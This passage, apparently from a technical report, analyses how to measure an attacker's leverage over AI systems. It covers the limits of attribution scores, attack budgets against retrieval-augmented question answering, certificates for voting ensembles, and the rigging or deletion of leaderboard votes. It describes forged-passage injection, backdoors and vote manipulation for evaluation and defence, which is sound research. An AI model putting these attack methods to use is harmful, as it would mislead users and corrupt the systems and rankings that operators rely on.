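Let x be the observed inputs and x_S the selection that contains only those in S. A deletion-based score is any score calculated solely from the system's outputs f(x_S). Any two systems that give the same output on every selection, as M and O do, therefore get the same scores, whether the output is a decision or a probability. This applies to removing one input or several, to Shapley values computed by leaving inputs out, and to ContextCite if both systems receive the same random selections.

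Deletion-based scores also put no upper limit on leverage. We can build two systems, A and B, from any system f so that both return f(x_S) on every selection S of the observed inputs. On any other set of inputs, A returns the original decision f(x) and B returns a different decision y. Replacing a passage with new text produces such a set, so one replacement flips B, while A keeps its decision even if an attacker replaces everything. A and B have the same deletion-based scores as f, so those scores are compatible with a leverage of 0 at every budget and with a leverage of 1 at a budget of one.

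The scores do give a lower limit on an attacker's leverage. An attacker who controls a passage can usually blank it or fill it with irrelevant text, which has roughly the effect of removing it. The attacker's leverage is then at least as large as the biggest effect of removing a single passage. A high removal score is therefore a sign of high leverage, but a low score doesn't rule it out.

The proof doesn't cover SHAP and integrated gradients, which evaluate the system on inputs other than the actual one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for them. Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline (or its average over many baselines). They are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature,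 a feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score a feature might have, and any behaviour of the model near the actual input, some moderately flexible model has both.

For example, suppose a model f has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. By completeness, the feature's score is f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. One such model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 to 11 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls at a rate of 100 per unit, passing through 1 at x = 1 and continuing to fall. The feature's score is 1 in both models. But an attacker who can move x by 0.05 from 1 changes the first model's output by 0.05 and the second's by 5. Raising x also lowers the second model's output, even though the score is positive. The gradients at x = 1 do differ, at 1 for the first model and −100 for the second.

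Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They asked whether the scores could show which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing on either task. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times to answer the specific question.

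These proofs show that attribution scores are not guaranteed to reveal leverage, but real models rarely agree exactly on every selection of inputs, so the scores may still give some information about it.

### A classifier that only one feature can change

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The classifier has three features, each 0 or 1, and four classes. If feature 1 is 1, the class is always 1. Otherwise, the class depends on features 2 and 3.

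| Features 2 and 3 | Class if feature 1 is 0 | Class if feature 1 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The actual input is (1, 0, 0), which is in class 1. An attacker can change the class by controlling feature 1, but not by controlling only features 2 and 3.

We calculate the SHAP scores by fixing some of the features at their actual values and averaging the class number over all values of the others. The second column of the next table gives these averages, and the last two are for the repaired scores discussed below.

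| Features fixed | Average class number | Share of inputs in class 1 | Always class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| All | 1 | 1 | Yes |

With three features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to adding a feature first, 1/6 to adding it after one particular other feature, and 1/3 to adding it last. So

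- feature 1: (1 − 1.5)/3 + (1 − 1.25)/6 + (1 − 1)/6 + (1 − 0.5)/3 = −1/24 ≈ −0.042
- feature 2: (1.25 − 1.5)/3 + (1 − 1)/6 + (0.5 − 1)/6 + (1 − 1)/3 = −1/6 ≈ −0.167
- feature 3: (1 − 1.5)/3 + (1 − 1)/6 + (0.5 − 1.25)/6 + (1 − 1)/3 = −7/24 ≈ −0.292

Feature 1, the only feature that can change the class, has the score closest to zero. Fixing it lowers the average by 0.5 when nothing else is fixed and raises it by 0.5 when the other two features are already fixed, so its effects almost cancel. Features 2 and 3 affect the average because they matter when feature 1 is 0, although it isn't 0 here. In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, which has two features, the decisive feature scores exactly 0 and the other scores 0.5.

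Averaging hides the leverage here, which is a different cause from the one in the previous proof. SHAP evaluates all eight possible inputs, including every one that an attacker could produce, so the calculation contains all the information needed to find the leverage before it averages the results.

### Asking whether the class stays the same

The scores above correctly divide up the difference between the class number, 1, and the average class number, 1.5, but they don't measure an attacker's leverage. Class numbers are only names, so swapping them would change the scores without changing what an attacker can do. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) therefore keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function. One of its alternatives is the share of inputs that stay in the original class, given in the third column of the table. Fixing feature 1 always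 raises this share from 0.5 to 1, and fixing feature 2 or 3 never changes it, so the new scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.

This corrects the example but isn't a general solution. Suppose a classifier has two features, each 0 or 1, and returns class 0 only for the input (0, 1). At (1, 1), only a change to feature 1 can flip the decision. The share of inputs in the original class is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 1/2 with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 scores 3/8, but feature 2 scores −1/8, although changing it doesn't help an attacker.

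Létoffé and colleagues also propose an all-or-nothing value function, which is 1 if the fixed features guarantee the original class and 0 otherwise. The resulting scores are 1, 0 and 0 in the three-feature example, and 1 and 0 in the two-feature one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this function a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the class. Huang and Marques-Silva had already shown that an irrelevant feature is never part of a minimal change that flips the decision. So these scores do identify which features an attacker could use.

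For some kinds of classifier, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed exactly and quickly, but the all-or-nothing scores are NP-hard to compute, which means that no fast method for all cases is known. Létoffé and colleagues therefore built a practical tool around the share-based version. They compared it with the standard SHAP software on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees. The standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the new tool did so in none. They took the trees from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so the rate of 43 in 112 is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

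Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, propose scores built directly from successful attacks. They list every minimal set of features that an attacker could change to flip the decision. For each set, they count the changes that flip the decision and split that count equally among the set's features. A feature's score is the sum of its shares divided by the number of sets on the list.

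In their example, no single change flips the decision, but changing any two of the three features can. One successful attack changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. The scores are therefore

- feature 1: (1/2 + 4/2)/3 = 5/6
- feature 2: (1/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1/2
- feature 3: (4/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1

These scores are zero only for irrelevant features, but they reflect how many attacks succeed rather than how large a budget an attacker needs. An attacker who controls any two of these features can flip the decision, so no pair gives more leverage than another. The number of successful attacks may still indicate how exploitable a pair is. Only one of the two possible changes that alter both feature 1 and feature 2 succeeds, while every change that alters both features in either of the other pairs does. An attacker choosing values at random would therefore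 succeed less often with features 1 and 2.

Three simple rules show what the repaired scores leave out. Each rule has three features, all equal to 1, and approves a payment:

| Rule for approval | Changes needed to flip it | All-or-nothing scores | Attack-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features are 1 | 1 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| At least two are 1 | 2 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| At least one is 1 | 3 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

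The scores are the same even though the flipping budgets are 1, 2 and 3. An evaluator who has listed the sets for the attack-based scores can still find the budget before any averaging, because it is the size of the smallest set.

Making the list is the difficult part. Huang and colleagues computed their scores quickly for decision trees, but the calculation for a more complex model of vehicle types took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. The method also assumes the features are independent. A retrieved passage can contain almost any text, so nobody could list every successful change to it.

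### When dependence and leverage agree

In a linear model, f(x) = b + Σwᵢxᵢ, each input's effect doesn't depend on the others. If an attacker can move any input by up to r, the most they can change the output through input i is r|wᵢ|. This is r times the size of the gradient, so gradients rank the inputs correctly. Gradients also give the leverage of an attacker who can change any k inputs, since the best attack changes the k inputs with the largest |wᵢ|.

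Attribution scores other than gradients may rank inputs in the wrong order even for a linear model, because they multiply each weight by the input's distance from a baseline. With weights of 3 and 1, actual values of 0.1 and 2, and a baseline of zero, removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give scores of 0.3 and 2. But an attacker who can move either input by 1 can change the output by 3 through the first and only 1 through the second. Gradients rank these inputs correctly, but they would be wrong if the attacker could move the second input by 10 and the first by only 1. They are only guaranteed to give the right order when the attacker can move every input by the same amount.

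Removal scores correctly rank passages by how much damage an attacker could do by replacing them if the system scores each passage separately, adds up the scores, and limits every passage to the same range. Suppose the limits are −3 and 3, and three passages contribute 2, 1 and 0.5 in favor of a payment. Removing them lowers the total by 2, 1 and 0.5, and replacing them with the worst possible forgeries lowers it by 5, 4 and 3.5. The order is the same, though the removal scores understate the damage. A language model that reads all its passages together doesn't have to work this way. ContextCite's linear equations can accurately predict the effect of removing sentences, but their only inputs are which sentences are present, so they can't predict the effect of changing what a sentence says.

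Dependence and leverage also agree for very small changes to numerical inputs. An attacker who can move input i by at most δ can change the output by up to about δ|∂f/∂xᵢ|, and the approximation improves as δ shrinks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, gradients reliably distinguish features the output is sensitive to from those it isn't, while SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to do so however small the change. Gradients are useful for images, where an attacker may want each pixel to change too little for anyone to notice. They are less useful for text, because replacing a word is already a large change and an attacker who writes a whole passage has no reason to stay close to the original.

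A single example among a million has very little weight in training, so the influence function can estimate its effect well even if its content is completely different from anything else in the data. Koh and Liang point out that their approximation allows a replacement example to be any distance from the original. But each calculation covers only one candidate example, so finding an adversary's leverage still requires searching for the worst one.

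## Setting the attacker's budget and bounding the worst case

An attacker with no limits can make any system give any output, so evaluators have to define what the attacker may do before they search for the worst case. Small differences in that definition can change the result severalfold.

### Specifying the attacker

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the bridge. Seven support 1932, and three repeat a misprint, 1923. A language model reads each passage separately and reports the year that passage supports. The system returns the year with the most votes, or no answer if two or more years tie for first place. The table gives the smallest number of passages an attacker needs to replace, add or delete.

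| What the attacker can do | To stop the answer 1932 | To get the answer 1923 | To get the answer 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace passages | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Add passages to the ten | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Delete passages | 4 | 5 | Impossible |

When an answer leads 1923 by seven votes to three, an attacker who replaces two of the passages supporting it creates a tie, and the system gives no answer. Replacing three makes 1923 win. Making 1952 win takes four replacements, because no honest passage supports it. The attacker's budget therefore depends on whether the goal is a specific output or any change at all, and testing one goal can give the wrong figure for the other.

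If the system keeps only the top k passages, an added passage replaces an honest one, as in the first section. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such injections from attacks that modify honest passages. An attacker who injects passages can't choose which honest ones drop out, because the lowest-ranked always go first. If the two lowest-ranked passages support 1932, two forgeries are enough to stop the system from giving that answer. If the three lowest-ranked are the misprints, the first three forgeries only take their place, and the attacker needs five.

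The table also assumes that the attacker can write only to the retrieved passages, but some attacks need two channels. In its taxonomy for predictive models, NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker must plant the backdoor and then supply the trigger. An evaluator who tested the two channels separately would find no leverage in either.

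Researchers count budgets in different units. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which presents a method of protecting training data, counts each insertion and each deletion as one change, so altering an example counts as two. In those units, all three entries in the first column of the table would be four.

A budget can also be a fraction. If the system retrieved twenty passages with the same 70:30 split, stopping the answer would take four replacements instead of two, but still 20% of the passages. A count better reflects the attacker's effort if they have to write and promote every page themselves, while a fraction is more natural if they control a fixed share of a data source. The type of attack may also limit the fraction. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested backdoor defences with up to 20% of the training images poisoned, but one of their attacks couldn't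 reach that level because it leaves the labels correct and so can only poison images from a single class. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, that is only 1% of the images.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. If they can replace two passages but can't tell which year each one supports, the chance that they pick two supporting 1932 is 21/45, so the attack works only 47% of the time. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and the user's question. In *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the retrieval software but not the language model's parameters. Assuming full knowledge is the cautious choice, because an attacker who knows less can't have more leverage.

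The remaining choices concern how to combine results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on the criterion for success, the distribution of goals, the attacker's conditions and the method of aggregation. Comparing rates that differ in these respects is, in the paper's analogy, like comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

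The average success rate for single attempts can't show how much an attacker gains from persistence. If every target is equally vulnerable, an attack that works 5% of the time will work at least once in 20 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the attack always works on 5% of targets and never on the rest, the average rate is the same, but 20 attempts still succeed against only 5% of targets.

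Averaging over targets can hide the worst ones. Suppose a system of this kind answers 100 questions, with ten passages for each. The votes are unanimous on 90 questions and split six to four on the other ten. An attacker who can replace one passage can force a tie on those ten questions but can't change the result on the others. The average leverage is 0.1, but the leverage on the worst target is 1. The average is suitable if the attacker can't choose the question. If they can, and any wrong answer would serve their purpose, they will choose one of the ten.

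A full specification might read as follows: the attacker can inject up to two passages into the top ten, knows the system and the question, wants the answer 1952, and has one attempt; the evaluator averages the results over 200 questions drawn at random from the system's logs.

### The leverage curve

Language models can give different outputs when they receive the same input twice, so leverage has to be a difference between probabilities. Let Y be the set of outputs that the attacker would accept, which may be one chosen answer or everything except the usual one. The *leverage curve* gives, for each budget k,

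- L(k) = the supremum of P( f(x′) is in Y ) − P( f(x) is in Y ), over every x′ that the attacker can produce with a budget of at most k

If the system always gives the same output for the same input and the attacker would accept any other output, this is the same as Lₖ in the first section. The curve starts at zero and never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker doesn't have to spend the whole budget. Its highest possible value is 1 minus the probability of the target output without an attack. If a system already answers 1952 in 30% of runs, an attack that raises this to 90% has an effect of 0.6, and no attack can have an effect above 0.7.

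The *breakdown budget* is the smallest k at which L(k) reaches a stated threshold. Suppose a system gives the target output in 4% of runs without an attack, and the best possible attacks with one, two and three passages raise this to 10%, 55% and 90%. L(k) is then 0.06, 0.51 and 0.86. With a threshold of 0.5 the breakdown budget is two passages, and with a threshold of 0.8 it is three. For a system that approves thousands of payments a day, a rise of 6 percentage points in the rate of wrong approvals could be ruinous, so a threshold of 0.05 would make more sense, and the breakdown budget would be one. Evaluators should set the threshold before they see the curve, since they could otherwise pick one that makes the system look more robust.

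### Lower bounds from attacks and upper bounds from certificates

Evaluators cannot try every text an attacker might write, so they usually have to bound the leverage curve from above and below. A successful attack proves that leverage is at least as large as the attack's effect, and a certificate proves that it is at most a certain size. Where leverage falls between these bounds remains unknown.

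The lower bound is the effect of the best attack anyone has found, and measurement errors can distort it. If an evaluator tries 100 attacks and reports the highest success rate, part of that rate may be luck. Running the winning attack again and reporting only the new runs avoids this. A person or program also has to judge whether each output counts as a success, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such judges are often highly imperfect. A judge that mistakes 5% of harmless outputs for successes would produce a 5% success rate for a system that no attack can affect. Subtracting the success rate measured without an attack, as the leverage curve does, removes this error if the judge makes it equally often with and without the attack.

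A system's performance under a tested attack overestimates its worst-case performance whenever a better attack exists. Xiang and colleagues call treating the two as equal a common pitfall, and stronger attacks have overturned the claims made for many defences. NIST likewise notes that most defences for AI systems are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, and that new attacks may defeat them.

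A certificate covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For question answering, Xiang and colleagues report *certifiable robust accuracy*, the share of questions on which the system provably gives the correct answer whatever the attacker writes in a given number of passages. In one of their tests, the system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and they could certify its answers to 38% of all questions. An attacker might be able to change the correct answers to the other 33%.

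Suppose the best known attack with one forged passage changes 20 of 100 answers, and a certificate proves that 55 others can't change. The average leverage is then between 0.20 and 0.45, since it is unknown whether the remaining 25 answers can be changed. Leverage is also at least 0.20 when the attacker can forge two or more passages, and a certificate for two passages would also hold for one.

Better attacks and better proofs both narrow the gap, but they may not narrow it much for a language model that reads all its passages together, because one forged passage can change how the model interprets the others. It may be easier to build a system whose worst case is simple to calculate. Xiang and colleagues do this by having the model read small groups of passages separately and then combining the results in a way that limits each group's effect.

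### The vote-margin certificate

Voting is the simplest way to combine separate results. Suppose that the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, so the margin is m = a − b. An attacker who controls one voter can lower the margin by at most 2, by moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which uses this step in a proof about training data, notes that moving the vote to a third answer lowers the margin by only 1. After r corrupted votes, the margin is therefore at least m − 2r. The leader is sure to stay ahead as long as

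m − 2r > 0, or r < m/2

When ten isolated sources vote seven to three, the margin is 4. Replacing one source leaves a margin of at least 2, so it can't change the result. Replacing two can force a tie. The same calculation gives the last entry in the first row of the earlier table. The year 1952 starts with no votes, so the margin over it is 7. Three replacements leave a margin of at least 1, so the attacker needs a fourth.

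The outcome of a tie depends on the system's rules. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and give ties to the lower number. If c is the leading answer and n_c is its number of votes, their certified budget is

- ρ = the smallest value of ( n_c − n_c′ − t ) / 2 over every other answer c′, rounded down, where t is 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 if it would lose

For a vote of seven to three, this is 2 if the leading answer would win the tie and 1 if it would lose.

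If an attacker who controls a source can set that source's vote, the certificate is exact, because forgeries that reach the bound are easy to write. The upper and lower bounds then meet, so the whole leverage curve is known. If the model sometimes ignores a forged passage, the true leverage may be lower than the certified bound.

The proof requires each change by the attacker to affect only one voter, and it is easy to overlook cases where this fails. Xiang and colleagues group passages that are adjacent in the ranking. If the groups are pairs, a forgery inserted at the top moves every later passage down one place, so every pair changes. A certificate for this system has to account for such shifts as well as for the groups that contain a forgery.

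Levine and Feizi avoid the same problem in training data. They divide the examples into k parts, train a separate classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part by turning it into a number. That number depends only on the example, so inserting one doesn't move the others. An altered example can move to a different part and affect two classifiers, so it counts as two units of their budget. Training also has to be deterministic, or a classifier's vote could change without any change to its data, so they sort the examples and fix the random seed before training each classifier. More parts allow a larger margin, but each classifier learns from fewer examples.

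If ten voters all read the same forged page, they are not isolated, and that page could change all ten votes. The vote can still hold, but only if the individual voters resist the attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for an odd number of models that read the same input. If more than half of them give the same answer, and no permitted change to the input would alter any of those models' answers, then the majority answer can't change either. Using this result requires proving that each of those models is robust, which is the difficulty that isolation was meant to avoid.

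Some certificates bound a quantity other than the decision. Tan and colleagues take every subset of n passages from the K that the system retrieves, and convert each subset into a vector. They find the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, and use the subset at its center to inform the answer. Their certificate bounds the angle by which forged passages can move that center. It holds only if more than half of the subsets are free of forgeries. With ten passages taken in pairs, two forgeries leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, which is enough, but three leave 21, which is too few.

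The limit on the angle is three times the estimated radius of the ball. Since no two vectors can be more than 180 degrees apart, the limit gives no information once the radius reaches 60 degrees. Even a small angle doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same, because a language model may respond very differently to two similar inputs. To know whether a payment decision can flip, an operator still needs a separate proof that connects the angle to the decision.

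### Why random tests do not bound the worst case

When a proof isn't available, an evaluator might insert many random passages and count the wrong answers. Suppose there are none in 300 independent trials. If the true failure rate is π, the probability of this result is (1 − π)³⁰⁰. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is the value of π that makes this probability 5%:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

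The failure rate on random passages is probably below about 1%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. A common approximation, the "rule of three", puts the limit at 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials.

The calculation applies only to passages drawn in the same way as the 300. System O from the first section obeys any passage labeled "official correction". If one random passage in a million has this label, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 99.97%. An evaluator would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But an attacker who knows about the label can include it every time, so O's leverage at a budget of one passage is 1. More trials wouldn't correct the error, because they would only give a more precise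 estimate of the one-in-a-million failure rate on random passages.

The same limit applies to tests with known attacks. If 300 attempts with one published attack all fail, that attack probably succeeds less than 1% of the time on similar targets, but a different attack might succeed every time. The 1% estimate also assumes that the attempts are independent, and 300 rewordings of one forged passage may all fail for the same reason. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a study reports no side effects from a drug, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For an AI system, the equivalent is to ask how hard the evaluator tried to break it.

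### How often researchers test defences against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack to get around it. Testing with adaptive attacks usually gives a much better lower bound on leverage than testing with attacks that predate the defence, but it can't prove that a system is safe.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers that propose or test ways of protecting retrieval systems. The literature search ran up to July 2026, and two annotators independently read every paper. Only 48 of the 118 papers (41%) received the best of three ratings for testing against adaptive attacks or other difficult conditions. Yet 108 papers (92%) reported that their method improved protection, nine reported mixed results and one reported that its method made things worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this success rate largely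 to weak tests.

The survey covers privacy and copyright as well as manipulation. Of its 47 papers on system integrity, which include work on forged passages and on tracing answers to their sources, 51% received the best rating for adaptive testing, so the problem is somewhat less severe for the attacks that matter most here. Adapting the attack can make a large difference. In one paper, a detector of forged documents missed up to about 96% of them when the attacker knew how it worked.

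Liu and colleagues also recorded how much the simulated attacker could interact with the system:

| Interaction allowed | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| One query | 51 |
| Several queries fixed in advance | 31 |
| Several queries that respond to earlier answers | 11 |

These figures are harder to interpret for forged passages, because an attacker who has studied a defence can write a passage to evade it without sending the system any queries. They matter more when an attacker tries to extract private information. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that stops the model Qwen3-8B from copying any eight consecutive words from its sources. An attacker who adjusted each query based on the previous answers recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three, so a test that stopped at two queries would have made the filter look effective.

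Adaptive testing appears to be more common for backdoors. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. They write in their introduction that such tests almost never happen, but their own count contradicts this. The 58% isn't directly comparable with the 41% in the retrieval survey, because considering an adaptive attacker at all is a lower standard than earning the best rating for it. Many of the tests were easy in other respects. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both, which are sets of small images, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021.

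An adaptive attack isn't always the strongest one. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, BadNets, a simple attack from 2017 that adds a visible pattern to images, succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence. Evaluators should therefore try old attacks as well as new ones, and take the highest success rate as a lower bound on the worst case.

The result also depends on who designs the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers were often more successful than automated attacks against defences for language models, and urges developers to make their defences easy for people to query and probe. Automated attacks may have improved since then, but an evaluator who uses only one kind of attacker could still miss what the other would find. In the retrieval literature, only one of the 118 papers received the best rating for independent evaluation, because researchers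 almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had implemented themselves.

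## Finding the smallest set of data that reverses a result

An attacker who can only delete data has a finite number of options, but usually far too many for an evaluator to try them all. There are about 1.05 billion ways to choose four points from 400, and at one second per analysis, checking them all would take over 33 years. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager give a method that needs only the original analysis, a sort and one further analysis. They wrote it for economists who want to know whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of its participants. The method approximates the leverage of an attacker who can delete a set number of data points.

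### Score, sort, sum and refit

Give each of N data points a weight, which is 1 if the point is in the data and 0 if someone has deleted it. Let φ be the number behind the conclusion, such as an average or the difference between two scores. The influence score ψₙ is the rate at which φ changes as the weight of point n changes, starting from the full data. It equals the influence function at that point, divided by N. Deleting a set S then changes φ by approximately

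- −(the sum of ψₙ over the points in S)

Because this forecast is a sum, the k deletions that should lower φ the most are the k points with the largest scores. The method therefore has four steps:

1. Analyze the full data and compute every score.
2. Sort the scores.
3. Add them up from the largest down until the forecast reverses the conclusion.
4. Delete those points and repeat the analysis.

The ten values 9, 8, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, −3 and −4 have a mean of 1, so the conclusion is that the mean is positive. The score of a value x, (x − 1)/10, estimates how much the mean drops when x is deleted. The scores of 9 and 8 are 0.8 and 0.7, so deleting 9 should leave a mean of 0.2, and deleting both should leave −0.5. The actual mean of the remaining eight values is −0.875, so the estimated drop was too small, but the predicted change of sign was correct.

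Rerunning the analysis without the chosen points gives the true result of deleting them, however they were chosen, so if the conclusion reverses, the worst case is at least that bad. A search that finds no such set is much weaker evidence, because the forecast is a straight-line approximation that may pick the wrong points and becomes less accurate as the share of deleted data grows. Even when the sum of all the helpful scores is too small to reverse the conclusion, Broderick, Giordano and Meager warn against taking this as proof that no amount of deletion would reverse it.

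One test of the method used a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. The method predicted that deleting one household would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.40, and rerunning the analysis without that household gave 0.4. The change of sign means little by itself, because the original estimate was not distinguishable from zero. However, deleting 15 households produced a statistically significant effect of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

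In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, most of the results were highly significant, yet deleting about 0.5% of the sample changed the sign of most of them. Some predictions about the effect of deleting data proved wrong when the analysis was repeated. For one measure of health, deleting 381 people was predicted to produce a significant effect in the opposite direction, but the new estimate was −0.043 with a standard error of 0.024, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

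A larger sample doesn't necessarily make a conclusion harder to reverse by deleting data. Let Δ be the distance from the estimate to the point where the conclusion changes, and let σ be the standard deviation of the scores after multiplying them by the sample size N. The conclusion is forecast to reverse when Δ/σ is below a threshold that depends on the share of data deleted and the shape of the distribution of scores, but hardly on N. For normally distributed scores and a share of 1%, the threshold is about 0.027. The standard error, by contrast, is σ/√N, so it shrinks as the sample grows.

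Suppose an estimate from a million points is 0.01σ above zero. That is ten standard errors, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation. But if the scores are bell-shaped, deleting the worst 0.33% of the points would bring the estimate down to zero. That is still about 3,300 points, so an attacker who has to pay for each deletion would pay more than in a small sample.

### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

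Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking players. If models i and j have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, then

- the probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two sides with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives the higher-scoring side about a 95% chance. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. The site counts a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as two wins for the side that won.

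The more surprising a vote is, the more it influences a model's score. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win raises its score in proportion to 0.05, and a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.95. One loss therefore cancels about 19 wins against the same opponent.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the deletion method to several leaderboards of this kind in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. For each leaderboard, they looked for votes whose removal would swap a model at the top with one below it, starting with the closest pairs, and then refitted the scores. In some of the datasets, a language model voted instead of people.

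| Ranking | Voters | Votes in total | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
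| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The new scores confirmed every change in the table, but smaller sets of data may produce the same changes. In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, one of the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, lost to a much weaker model. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it judged both times that a typical user would have preferred the stronger model's answer. The votes may have been careless, or the voters may have had unusual tastes. An administrator who removed the two votes as errors would also change which model came first.

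Rankings look much more stable when votes are deleted at random. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader kept its place in 77 of the runs. In all the other rankings, the leader kept its place in every run. Using confidence intervals doesn't prevent a few votes from changing the result. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap, and deleting 29 selected votes (0.05%) changed which models shared first place.

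Few deletions were needed partly because the leading models had almost equal scores. When the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. They suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because experts did the voting, on 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. The experts can't be the whole reason, since MT-bench also held up fairly well with a language model voting. It also has only six models, so fewer of them are likely to have nearly equal scores. Its advantage is smaller when counted in votes instead of shares, at 92 deletions against 61 for Search Arena.

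Outsiders usually can't delete votes from a website, but they can cast new ones. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this using about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. Their attacker wants to raise a chosen model's rank and can recognize models from their answers. The site chooses which two models each voter compares, and with over 190 models, any given model appears in only about 1% of pairs. An attacker who rigs only the votes that involve the chosen model may need more than 10,000 votes to raise it one place. But votes between other models also shift its relative position, because all the scores are fitted together. The simulated attacker improved the model's rank with only hundreds of votes by rigging the vote on every pair that came up.

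The two deletions and the hundreds of added votes aren't directly comparable. Min and colleagues used about 30 times as much data and aimed to promote a chosen model, which might be far from the top. Even so, 300 votes out of 1.7 million is only 0.018%. The larger difference is that someone deleting votes can pick the two most damaging ones from the entire record, while someone adding votes has to work with the pairs the site offers. If the attacker could choose the pairs and the top two models had played about equally often, adding a fake upset loss for the leader would narrow the gap by about as much as deleting a similar loss for the runner-up.

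### Joint influence and masking

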